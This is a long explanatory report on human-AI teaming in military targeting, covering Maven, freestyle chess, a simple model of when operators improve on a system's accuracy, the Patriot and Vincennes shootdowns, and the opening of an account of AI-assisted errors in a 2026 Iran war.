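# Training operators to understand opaque AI systems in chains of command

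## What does it mean to call the human-AI team the weak link?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search sensor data, pick out possible targets and propose what to do about them. Much of this software consists of decision support systems, which give a person information or a recommendation but leave the decision to that person. The operator is the person who works directly with the program and accepts, changes or rejects its output. The operator rarely makes the final decision. The result goes through a chain of command, in which information passes up and orders pass down, and someone several steps away from the operator gives the order.

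Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that users cannot tell how the system reached an output. The usual example is image recognition, where a neural network learns from large numbers of labelled pictures to tell a lorry from a missile launcher. What it learns is stored in millions of numerical weights that mean nothing to a person who reads them. Designers can add explanations, which give the user information about why the system produced a particular output, for example by highlighting a patch of the picture. They can also aim for transparency, where a display continuously shows what the system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. The organisation can instead prepare users through familiarisation, which is anything that teaches them how a particular system behaves before they work with it. Familiarisation aims to give them a good mental model, a working picture of what the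 system does, when it is right and when it fails.

Calling the human-AI team the weak link means that an accurate system and competent people can still make bad decisions together. "Team" has a fairly loose meaning here. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the National Academies' review of research for military use, borrows a definition that covers one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to finish a task. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman dislikes the word because he doubts that designers can build the perfect teammate the word implies. He prefers "supertools" that leave people in control. The committee behind the review kept "team", reasoning that person and system depend on each other for the result, and the weak-link claim depends only on that.

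### From the sensor to the commander

The US military's Maven Smart System is an example of this arrangement. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, it is the Defense Department's flagship AI platform and draws on many data feeds, including software that recognises targets automatically. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir, the vendor, claims the number doubles every six months, from which CSIS infers that there are about 80,000 now.

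Suppose a drone films a vehicle beside a warehouse. The footage joins a stream of video, radar and radio signals from more than 150 kinds of sensor, according to *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, an article on the military news site Sandboxx. Neural networks detect people, vehicles and equipment in the stream, classify them and attach a location to each. The system can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour from these detections, and another tool recommends a weapon for each target. The vehicle now appears as a box on an image, labeled "launcher".

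The operator in this case is an intelligence analyst, who gets the image with the box. The analyst can consider whether the object in the box looks like a launcher and can call up other imagery or intercepted signals. But the analyst cannot tell why the network chose that label or, without being taught, how often it gets launchers wrong in low sun or from this angle.

The analyst passes the target to the staff. Defense One (March 2026), following Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, describes the usual sequence. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets and "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with available munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences of various strikes, planners turn the database into a war plan, and an operations staff issues the orders to flying units. "Staff officer"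 therefore covers several jobs, and each of these people makes a real check. But the weaponeer's calculations would not reveal that a vehicle labeled as a launcher is actually a milk tanker.

The commander chooses among the options. An official told Defense One (September 2026) that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now see them within minutes, with the detections already marked. Commanders can therefore look at the evidence, but they see the system's answer at the same time.

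In outline, and allowing for differences between headquarters, the view from each position looks like this:

| Person | What arrives | What the person can check | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | An image with a marked and labelled detection | Whether the object fits the label; whether other sources agree | Why the network chose the label; how often it errs in such conditions |
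| Staff officer | A target entry with type, place and proposed weapon | Munitions, legal limits, no-strike lists, fit with the plan | Whether the analyst studied the image or only confirmed the label |
| Commander | A few options with a summary of each | Purpose, priority, acceptable risk | Which parts came from software; how many people formed a view of their own |

Doubt is the information most easily lost as a report moves up the chain of command. An analyst who thought "probably a launcher, but the angle is bad" may pass on only "launcher", and nobody above can recover the rest. Defense Daily's commentary *Human judgment is the artificial intelligence edge* predicts that analysts will defer to AI assessments that look authoritative and arrive fast, and that commanders will then get decision packages built around the AI's framing of the problem. This is only a forecast, but the way the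 work is organized makes it plausible.

Fewer people also review the nominations. The head of the US agency for geospatial intelligence gave an example, reported by Breaking Defense (2025), in which a 20-person cell using Maven tools matched or exceeded the performance of the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people divided 1,000 nominations an hour evenly, each nomination would get 72 seconds of one person's time. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate and doesn't describe any actual headquarters, because the two figures come from different settings and 1,000 is a ceiling.

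### The chess tournament of 2005

Much of the military writing on human-AI teams goes back to an episode in chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, wondered what would happen if a player and a machine worked as partners. He tried it in 1998 in a match against Veselin Topalov, with each player using a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov (2010) explained in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

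In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Strong grandmasters entered with several computers each. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two purpose-built Hydra supercomputers failed to reach the quarter-finals. Two American amateurs with three computers won. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a computer and a good way of working beats both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a computer and a poor way of working.

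Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen described how they worked in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). Their US ratings were 1685 and 1381, ordinary club strength, and they used household PCs. They first listed candidate moves, usually three or fewer, drawn from their own experience or from what the chess programs agreed on. Each then analysed different lines. When either found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the programs' evaluations, mainly those of Shredder and Fritz. They counted it as a strength that they knew in detail how each program evaluated particular kinds of position, and that they understood the "horizon effect", a program's tendency to misjudge positions whose consequences lie beyond its search depth. They also overruled the programs. In a decisive game of the final against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, almost every program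 rated a pawn move highest at move 23, but the pair played a queen move because they judged that it would drive the enemy queen to a worse square.

The winning pair had mental models of their systems, more than one system to compare, and a routine for settling disagreements. Stephen had also played hundreds of practice games with the opening that they used to surprise Dobrov, and they gained time on the clock while he was still working it out. One tournament with one winning pair cannot show how much of the win came from their process and how much from their preparation.

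Later papers nonetheless cite the result. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021), a review led from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, gives as its "classic example" novices who team up with an intelligent agent and outplay masters. This version loses the point of the example, because the grandmasters of 2005 had computers too. *Weak Human, Strong Force* (Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, 2022) includes that detail. It calls Kasparov's conclusion "Kasparov's Law", applies it to military command, and adds that the "weak human" is someone who understands the computer's rules, not someone inept or untrained.

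### The operator, the cooperation or the organisation

Calling the human-AI team weak does not identify who or what needs to improve. One answer is the operator. Phillips-Levine and colleagues argue that operators who do not understand a system's limits ask it the wrong questions or order the wrong actions. In their hypothetical example, a monitoring system processes hundreds of refinery maintenance bulletins and thousands of cargo manifests, detects planned shutdowns and delayed tankers in a hostile country, and reports that the country is preparing economic blackmail. An analyst could best judge that report by knowing what kinds of delay the system had found, how unusual they are, and whether something else explains them.

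Operators go wrong in two ways. Automation bias is following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting automated advice that is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system provoked aversion. Early versions pulled the aircraft up when there was no danger, so many pilots began switching the system off. Pilots still distrusted it after the fault was fixed, and went without a device that by then saved lives. On this view, the remedy is calibrated reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) defines calibration as the match between a user's trust and what the technology can do. Phillips-Levine and colleagues would recruit and train operators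 for calibrated reliance, and would remove from AI-supported work any operator who keeps overriding the system without cause.

Another answer is that the fault lies in how person and system work together. Ryseff (2024), in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, argues that people's instincts about working with AI often mislead them, so the team does worse than the algorithm would alone. The goal is complementary performance, in which person and system together do better than either does alone, but it is hard to achieve. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) cites many studies in which the team fell short of the AI, and a meta-analysis of human-AI combinations found that they did worse on average than the better partner alone. Ryseff gives an example in which neither partner is at fault. Developers who want a high score will train a bomb detector on badly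 hidden bombs, which soldiers can spot anyway. A detector that found fewer bombs, but only ones that soldiers miss, would help more despite its lower score. A National Academies committee judged that a team will not beat person or AI alone unless people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its input, and control it in time.

Calling the team the weak link can also mean that the organisation prepared neither the person nor the cooperation between person and machine. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. Sometimes the person should not intervene. The US Navy's manual for the F/A-18 tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better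 and a correction by hand makes a crash more likely. Somebody had to test that, write it down and teach it. Kahn notes that armed forces can do this because they control their users through testing, doctrine and training to a degree that few companies can. But Konaev and colleagues found one gap in this work. Few US military research programmes on AI studied trust in human-machine teams directly, and most effort went into building trustworthy features into the machine.

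The chess result fits the cooperation reading best. The grandmasters were much stronger players and other entrants had more computing power, but the amateurs, Cramton and Stephen, won through the way they combined human and computer play, with some help from their openings. However, they chose their own programs, tested them for as long as they liked and designed their own routine. An analyst in a targeting cell does none of this, because other people pick the system, set the pace and decide how much practice comes first. Military operators who lack a mental model of the system have often had no chance to form one, so a diagnosis that stops at the operator seems incomplete.

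### When a team beats its system

A little algebra shows how good an operator has to be. Take a task with two options, launcher or not a launcher, in which the system recommends one and the operator accepts or rejects it. Let

- *a* be the probability that the system is right,
- *r* the probability that the operator accepts the advice when it is right,
- *w* the probability that the operator accepts the advice when it is wrong.

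The final answer is right if the system is right and the operator accepts, which has probability *a·r*. It is also right if the system is wrong and the operator rejects, which has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*), since with two options the rejection of a wrong answer leaves the right one. Hence

team accuracy = *a·r* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*).

The team beats the system if this exceeds *a*. Subtracting *a·r* from both sides gives

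(1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) > *a*(1 − *r*).

On the left stand the errors that the operator catches, on the right the correct answers that the operator throws away. Dividing through by (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) gives the condition in its most useful form:

(1 − *w*)/(1 − *r*) > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The right-hand side is the odds that the system is right. The left-hand side measures discrimination, meaning how many times more likely the operator is to reject a piece of advice when it is wrong than when it is right.

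Suppose an operator accepts 95% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice. This operator is six times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice (30% versus 5%), and so improves on the system only when the system's odds of being right are below 6, which is an accuracy below six in seven, or 85.7%. If the system is right 70% of the time, its odds are 2.33, and the operator raises accuracy to 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.755. If the system is right 90% of the time, its odds are 9, and the same operator lowers accuracy to 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885.

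| System alone | Team (*r* = 0.95, *w* = 0.70) | Share of errors the operator must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75.5% | 11.7% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 45% |
| 95% | 91.75% | 95% |
| 99% | 94.35% | impossible |

The operator is the same in every row. As the system becomes more accurate, the operator must be better at telling right advice from wrong to improve on it. This requirement rises steeply because, at high accuracy, nearly all the advice an operator rejects is good. An operator who rejects 5% of right advice cannot improve a system that is more than 95.2% accurate, even by catching every error.

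Something similar happened in chess, and the lesson of 2005 should be read alongside these later results. In June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing alone won the main stage of a freestyle event with 112 participants, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* analyzed 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008. It found that teams matched a strong program's preferred moves more often than computers alone did, but made slightly larger errors. By the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, where players may use programs freely and think for days, hardly anyone could add anything. Setting aside one win through a clerical error and the games of a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all of his, the other 120 games produced one ordinary decisive result, according to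 The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). The champion, Jon Edwards, admitted in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that he owed one of his two victories to that error.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten experimental datasets, none of them military, in which people used AI advice to judge such things as skin lesions, deepfakes and news headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time. People who started out wrong switched to the AI's correct answer in only 34% of cases, while people who started out right kept their answer against wrong advice in 80%. Including the cases in which person and AI agreed from the start, these averages give roughly *r* = 0.82 and *w* = 0.55. The discrimination ratio is then about 2.5 against odds of 3.3, and the team should score about 73.5%, above the 69% that the same figures imply for people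 alone but below the AI's 77%. In some of the ten datasets, however, the advised people did beat the AI.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice (a high *w*) and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice (a low *r*). Counting how often people follow a system's advice does not measure either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that when a system is right two times in three, an operator who follows two-thirds of its advice may get every answer right or only a third of them, depending on which third they reject. *A Decision Theoretic Framework* points out that the operator never sees whether advice is right, only signs of how likely it is to be right. A high *w* may therefore come from a false idea of how reliable the system is, or from a poor decision by someone whose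 idea of it is accurate, and training would have to treat these differently.

The formula rests on several assumptions, and some of them matter a good deal.

The condition assumes that there are only two options. With more than two, rejecting a wrong answer does not guarantee choosing the right one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people a language model's two likeliest answers to the questions on which the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestions were correct, but by only 5.3 points, not a significant improvement, where the model was wrong. If only some rejections of wrong advice lead to the right answer, (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) must be multiplied by that share, which makes the condition harder to meet.

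The table assumes that people's habits stay fixed, so it holds *r* and *w* constant while *a* rises. But people who learn that a system has improved will probably accept more of its output, whether right or wrong, which raises both *r* and *w*.

The system's accuracy, *a*, is estimated from tests, and an enemy who changes camouflage can lower it overnight. An operator who makes a 90% accurate system worse is worth having when its accuracy drops to 70%. This seems to be the best argument for keeping operators who look unnecessary on paper, but it works only if they can still catch errors then.

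The formula assumes that missing a launcher and bombing a milk tanker are equally bad mistakes. If accepting a wrong recommendation is *k* times as bad as rejecting a right one, the right-hand side of the condition becomes *a*/(1 − *a*) divided by *k*. With *k* = 10, the operator from the worked example improves any system up to 98.4% accuracy. Whether that operator is a weak link or a safeguard therefore depends on how bad the organisation considers each mistake, which commanders and governments have to decide because it can't be calculated from accuracy figures.

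### From one operator to a chain

Reviewers higher in a chain of command catch additional errors only if they have something to check the recommendation against. Suppose three people examine a recommendation in turn, and each catches 30% of errors independently of the others. An error gets past all three with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so together they catch 65.7%. Now suppose that only the analyst examines the image, and the two people above see only the analyst's conclusion. Three people still approve the result, but the chain catches only the 30% of errors that the analyst would catch alone.

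Independent review also stops some right advice. If each of the three reviewers rejects 5% of right advice, and any one of them can stop a recommendation, only 85.7% of right advice gets through. The discrimination ratio of the whole chain is then 4.6, lower than the 6 of a single reviewer. A 70% system improves further, to 79.7%, but a 90% system drops to 83.7%. Here too, the conclusion reverses if the two kinds of error do unequal harm. Suppose a wrong recommendation that gets through does ten units of harm and a right one that somebody stops does one. Over 100 recommendations, the 90% system does 100 units of harm alone, 74.5 with one reviewer, and 47.1 with three independent reviewers. For lethal decisions the extra reviewers are worth having, provided that they actually review.

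Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and a second person, also without advice, breaks the tie if they disagree. When they reconstructed this procedure from the ten datasets, it was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all of them, by 4.45 percentage points when pooled. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases. The gain came entirely from cases in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did almost 12 points worse than advised people, because the tiebreaker sided with the first person against the AI's error only 47% of the time.

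That last figure is a problem for anyone who wants a chain of reviewers to stop wrong strikes. The tiebreakers had seen no advice, yet they still tended to make the AI's mistakes. Some cases are hard for people and AI alike, and a badly lit vehicle that misleads a neural network may well mislead two human reviewers too. The 65.7% is therefore the figure for three reviewers whose errors are independent. Reviewers are more likely to come near it if each has different evidence, such as a radar image, an intercepted call and an up-to-date list of schools, than if all three look at the same marked picture.

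## What went wrong when air defence crews did not understand their systems?

Air defence crews have worked with automated systems since the 1980s, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of their worst mistakes almost second by second. In 1988, the crew of the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was diving at them, while the ship's data showed it climbing. In 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot missile system shot down two allied aircraft after the system had reported incoming missiles. Neither the ship's system nor Patriot used machine learning. Patriot applied rules that engineers had written, but it was still opaque to its crews because they saw only the symbol that the rules produced.

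### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them and guides missiles to intercept them. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each launch. In automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space, as John Hawley recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot since the late 1970s. His early work suggested that the automatic mode was too "brittle" (bad at handling unusual or ambiguous cases) to use against aircraft. The Army at first told units not to use it. That changed with the Gulf War of 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage every step. The Army came out of the war with great faith in the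 automatic mode, and then reduced its crews' experience and training.

On the night of 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew on watch for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a code, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

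According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the Tornado's transponder had a fault the airmen did not know about, probably a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded those codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The classification rules were also broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq, and a Tornado coming in to land fitted them.

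The Army had taught Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". This crew had completed their training, but it had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The two findings are compatible because the crew did what the Army had taught them.

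The crew decided to launch, which suggests that the system was in semi-automatic mode. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong classification, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready. In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available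 launcher fired. Its missile switched on its own seeker near the supposed target, found a US Navy F-18 instead, and killed the pilot. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for failing to abort the missile in flight, which Hawley considers hindsight. Under the new safeguard, an order meant as preparation had the effect of an order to shoot, and the director had the wrong mental model of the system when giving it.

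The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days of war and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. None of the nine did any damage, and the board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about one per 20,000 flights but 18% of its eleven engagements. One of the two, the Tornado, was the only target of the eleven taken for an anti-radiation missile. A crew has to judge how likely it is that the object on the screen is really a missile, and when friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a tiny error rate makes a false alarm fairly likely.

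### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. Hawley was not surprised by what had happened. He had warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. A technical specialist on the Army's inquiry later told him that the paper had predicted everything.

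The diagnosis was that the Army had changed the operators' job without changing their training. An operator who once controlled each engagement now supervised a computer and had to notice the rare case in which it was wrong. Training consisted largely of what the Army's own board called "rote drills", in which crews learned fixed procedures and instructors assessed whether they carried them out correctly. Soldiers who passed could join the crew rotation. Crews learned what to do when a symbol appeared, but not when to doubt it. Hawley compares these operators to the software because both are brittle when a case falls outside the routine. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice. If a crew approves everything, the acceptance rates *r* and *w* are both 1, and the team is exactly as accurate as the machine.

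In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) proposed a different kind of training. Crews would first develop routine expertise, for when the equipment works as it should. This would require a proper analysis of what the job demands, better scenarios, clear performance standards, enough time to reach them, qualified instructors and useful feedback after each exercise. Crews would then build on this to develop adaptive expertise, the ability to cope when the automation fails or the situation fits no drill. The Defense Science Board had asked for something similar, including scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley adds that crews should use hard cases to learn when to trust the system and when to examine it more closely.

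Hawley and his co-authors expected problems with short training and quick job changes, with the air defence branch's traditional methods, and with soldiers' motivation to become specialists.

The Army adopted part of Hawley's advice. By 2017, according to Hawley, it had accepted that the system is not always right and had added oversight to engagement decisions. Training included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews to question the system's classifications. But courses were not much longer, most changes were additions to the old curriculum, and crew members still moved on before they became really proficient. Hawley is not a neutral judge of how well the Army took his advice, but he reports that mistakes like those of 2003 kept happening in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events did not go as expected.

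The most drastic change came after the F-18 shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its approval, even in self-defence. It still controlled their launches in 2017. No Patriot fired again in the 2003 campaign, so the campaign cannot show whether crews had learned anything from the two shootdowns.

### What Aegis displayed on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian military, and flew towards the ship. Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the *Vincennes* hit the plane and killed all 290 people aboard.

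The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found large differences between the ship's data tapes and the crew's statements.

| | Data in the ship's system | Crew's report after the shootdown |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude at launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
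| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Type of aircraft | None determined by the system | Iranian F-14 fighter |

Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was ascending, but it did not identify it as civilian, although Kahn and colleagues write that it did. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. An operator assigned the track its first label, "unknown-assumed enemy". The Mode III code was consistent with an airliner, but any aircraft can send one, and Iranian military aircraft had done so. The crew had correct information about the aircraft's climb, speed and code, from which they might have inferred that it was an airliner.

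The crew's mistaken belief that the airliner was an F-14 began when the identification supervisor queried it with a device whose search window stays where the operator puts it instead of following the aircraft. The supervisor left the window near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, and the device picked up a Mode II code, 1100, probably from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship had intelligence linking that code to Iranian F-14s, so the supervisor announced a possible F-14. Another crew member then attached the incorrect label "F-14" to the track on the large screens that the commanders used.

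The large screens could not show altitude in real time, which appeared instead on smaller readouts at individual consoles. The petty officer who coordinated tactical information called out, and eventually shouted, that the aircraft's altitude was falling, though the readout at that station should have shown a steady climb. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit an expected story. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer confused the aircraft's altitude with its range, which was falling.

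The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed these reports on without checking them against the readout in front of him. He later explained that "I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. The captain was occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. One officer read the display correctly and saw that the aircraft was slowly rising. He jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the warning had no further effect. The task force commander on another ship had already agreed to the attack, on condition that the *Vincennes* warn the aircraft first, but he had no live data link with which to check the identification, so his approval added no evidence.

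Crowe's first public account repeated the mistake, describing the aircraft as diving, at 7,000 to 9,000 feet and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty attributed one crew member's memory of 7,800 feet to the aircraft's fall, because it was at that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

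The officers who signed the inquiry disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe was doubtful, arguing that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact that the crew assumed to be hostile, and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

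### How far the two cases are opposites

The Tornado is a clear case of automation bias, because the crew followed a wrong classification. Algorithm aversion is a poor description of what happened on the *Vincennes*, even though people there acted against correct data. Aegis gave no advice about what the aircraft was, so there was none to reject. Nothing in the inquiry suggests that the crew distrusted the system, and most of the people who mattered didn't look at it. The stray code is in fact a small case of automation bias, as the supervisor took a reading at face value without considering where the device was pointing. Although one crew followed the system and the other acted against its data, both made a similar mistake. They accepted a report, from a machine or a colleague, that they had some means of questioning.

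### Patriot and Aegis compared

Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems because they do much the same job. Both can track and identify threats and fire on them without human input, so differences in their use should reflect choices by the Army and the Navy. With details from Hawley and the 1988 inquiry, the comparison looks like this:

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic modes | Identification and engagement can each be automatic; 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default | Crews can activate automatic functions separately, and can identify tracks by hand even in an autonomous mode |
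| Doctrine | React fast and trust the system | People decide, and equipment may be faulty |
| Crew | Members often leave before they are proficient | Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors share the identification of a track |
| Training and certification | Rote drills, which qualify a soldier for the crew rotation | Qualification for each post, and training that never ends |

There is little evidence that the Navy's training produced crews who trusted their systems too little, even if the Army's produced crews who trusted theirs too much. The manual that Kahn and colleagues quote on faulty equipment dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it cannot show what the *Vincennes* crew had learned. It is also less sceptical than it first seems, because it tells the crew to assume an enemy if time is short and no correct IFF reply comes. A Patriot crew following that rule would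 also have fired at the Tornado.

The *Vincennes* crew was not badly trained by the standards of the day either. The ship had the Navy's highest readiness ratings, and the captain's air defence adviser was an experienced officer. But the ship had missed two exercises designed for the Gulf because it left in a hurry, and its anti-air warfare coordinator had not finished qualifying for the post. According to Crist, this removed a double check on the reports, although the captain could not have foreseen it. Isolating the effect of training would require error rates for crews with different training in similar situations. The study gives no such rates, and the comparison is between one shootdown in a naval gun battle and two in a land war fifteen years later.

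### Training against the other causes

Faulty identification equipment is the strongest explanation in the Tornado case. The British board concluded that a reply to the encrypted IFF query would have prevented the engagement. But the Defense Science Board notes that this type of IFF had performed poorly in many exercises. A crew who knew that would have treated the lack of a reply as weak evidence that the aircraft was hostile. Better equipment and better training would both have helped, though the British board listed training and firing doctrine together as only one of eight contributory factors.

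Interface design contributed to both disasters. Patriot gave its operators few chances to influence an automatic engagement, and the Defense Science Board blamed its displays and software as well as the way the Army used it. On the *Vincennes*, the commanders had to look away from the large screens to find the altitude. After the inquiry, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing of operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Design cannot be the whole explanation, since the adviser could have checked the correct altitude but did not.

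The threat that a crew faces may matter more than either. The frigate USS *Sides* was about 18 miles from the *Vincennes* and tracked the same airliner. Two of its crew judged it to be a civilian flight and remembered reporting this, though the officer they reported to did not remember hearing it. The captain of the *Sides* judged the aircraft harmless after considering how close it would come to his ship, the limited ability of an F-14 to attack ships, and the absence of radar signals from the aircraft. The *Sides* belonged to the same navy, but it was not in a gunfight and the airliner was not heading straight for it. This is the closest the inquiry comes to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that circumstances mattered more than training.

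Rank explains less of what went wrong than one might expect. On the *Vincennes*, a petty officer's reports strongly influenced senior officers, partly because the petty officer saw the anti-air warfare coordinator as inexperienced and weak, and took the lead instead. The captain had moved his best air defence officer to a different post, where that officer also had to handle radio reports. In the F-18 case, by contrast, a battalion order took effect before anyone noticed that the batteries understood it differently from the person who gave it.

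The case for training is strongest where someone lacked a particular fact about the equipment. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had trained on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms, and the tactical director did not have in mind what "ready" would do in automatic mode. The *Vincennes* supervisor misread a device whose search window had to be moved by hand, and Fogarty asked the Navy to review its operator training for that device. He also proposed that missile exercises include target drones flying like airliners, and the Navy later ran a research programme on decisions under stress. The adviser on the *Vincennes* knew how to read an altitude, so another lesson on how Aegis works would probably not have helped him. He needed a practised habit of checking a trusted colleague's report against the readout with only seconds left.

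## How did AI-assisted errors pass up the chain in the 2026 Iran war?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used AI more in this war than in any earlier conflict, according to Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Journalists have traced how two errors in the war passed from one person to the next. In one, an analyst's chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship, and armed troops were preparing to board when officials found the mistake. In the other, on the first day of the war, US missiles hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. The evidence is thinner than for Patriot and the *Vincennes*, because most of it comes from anonymous sources rather than a published inquiry.

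### The Chinese ship

CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to the article, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that spring claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept the ship. Four people familiar with the episode told CNN about these plans, and the long extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) include the number of sources for each detail. Two said that armed troops were preparing to board. Two, including one who had described the troops, said that military aircraft were already in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

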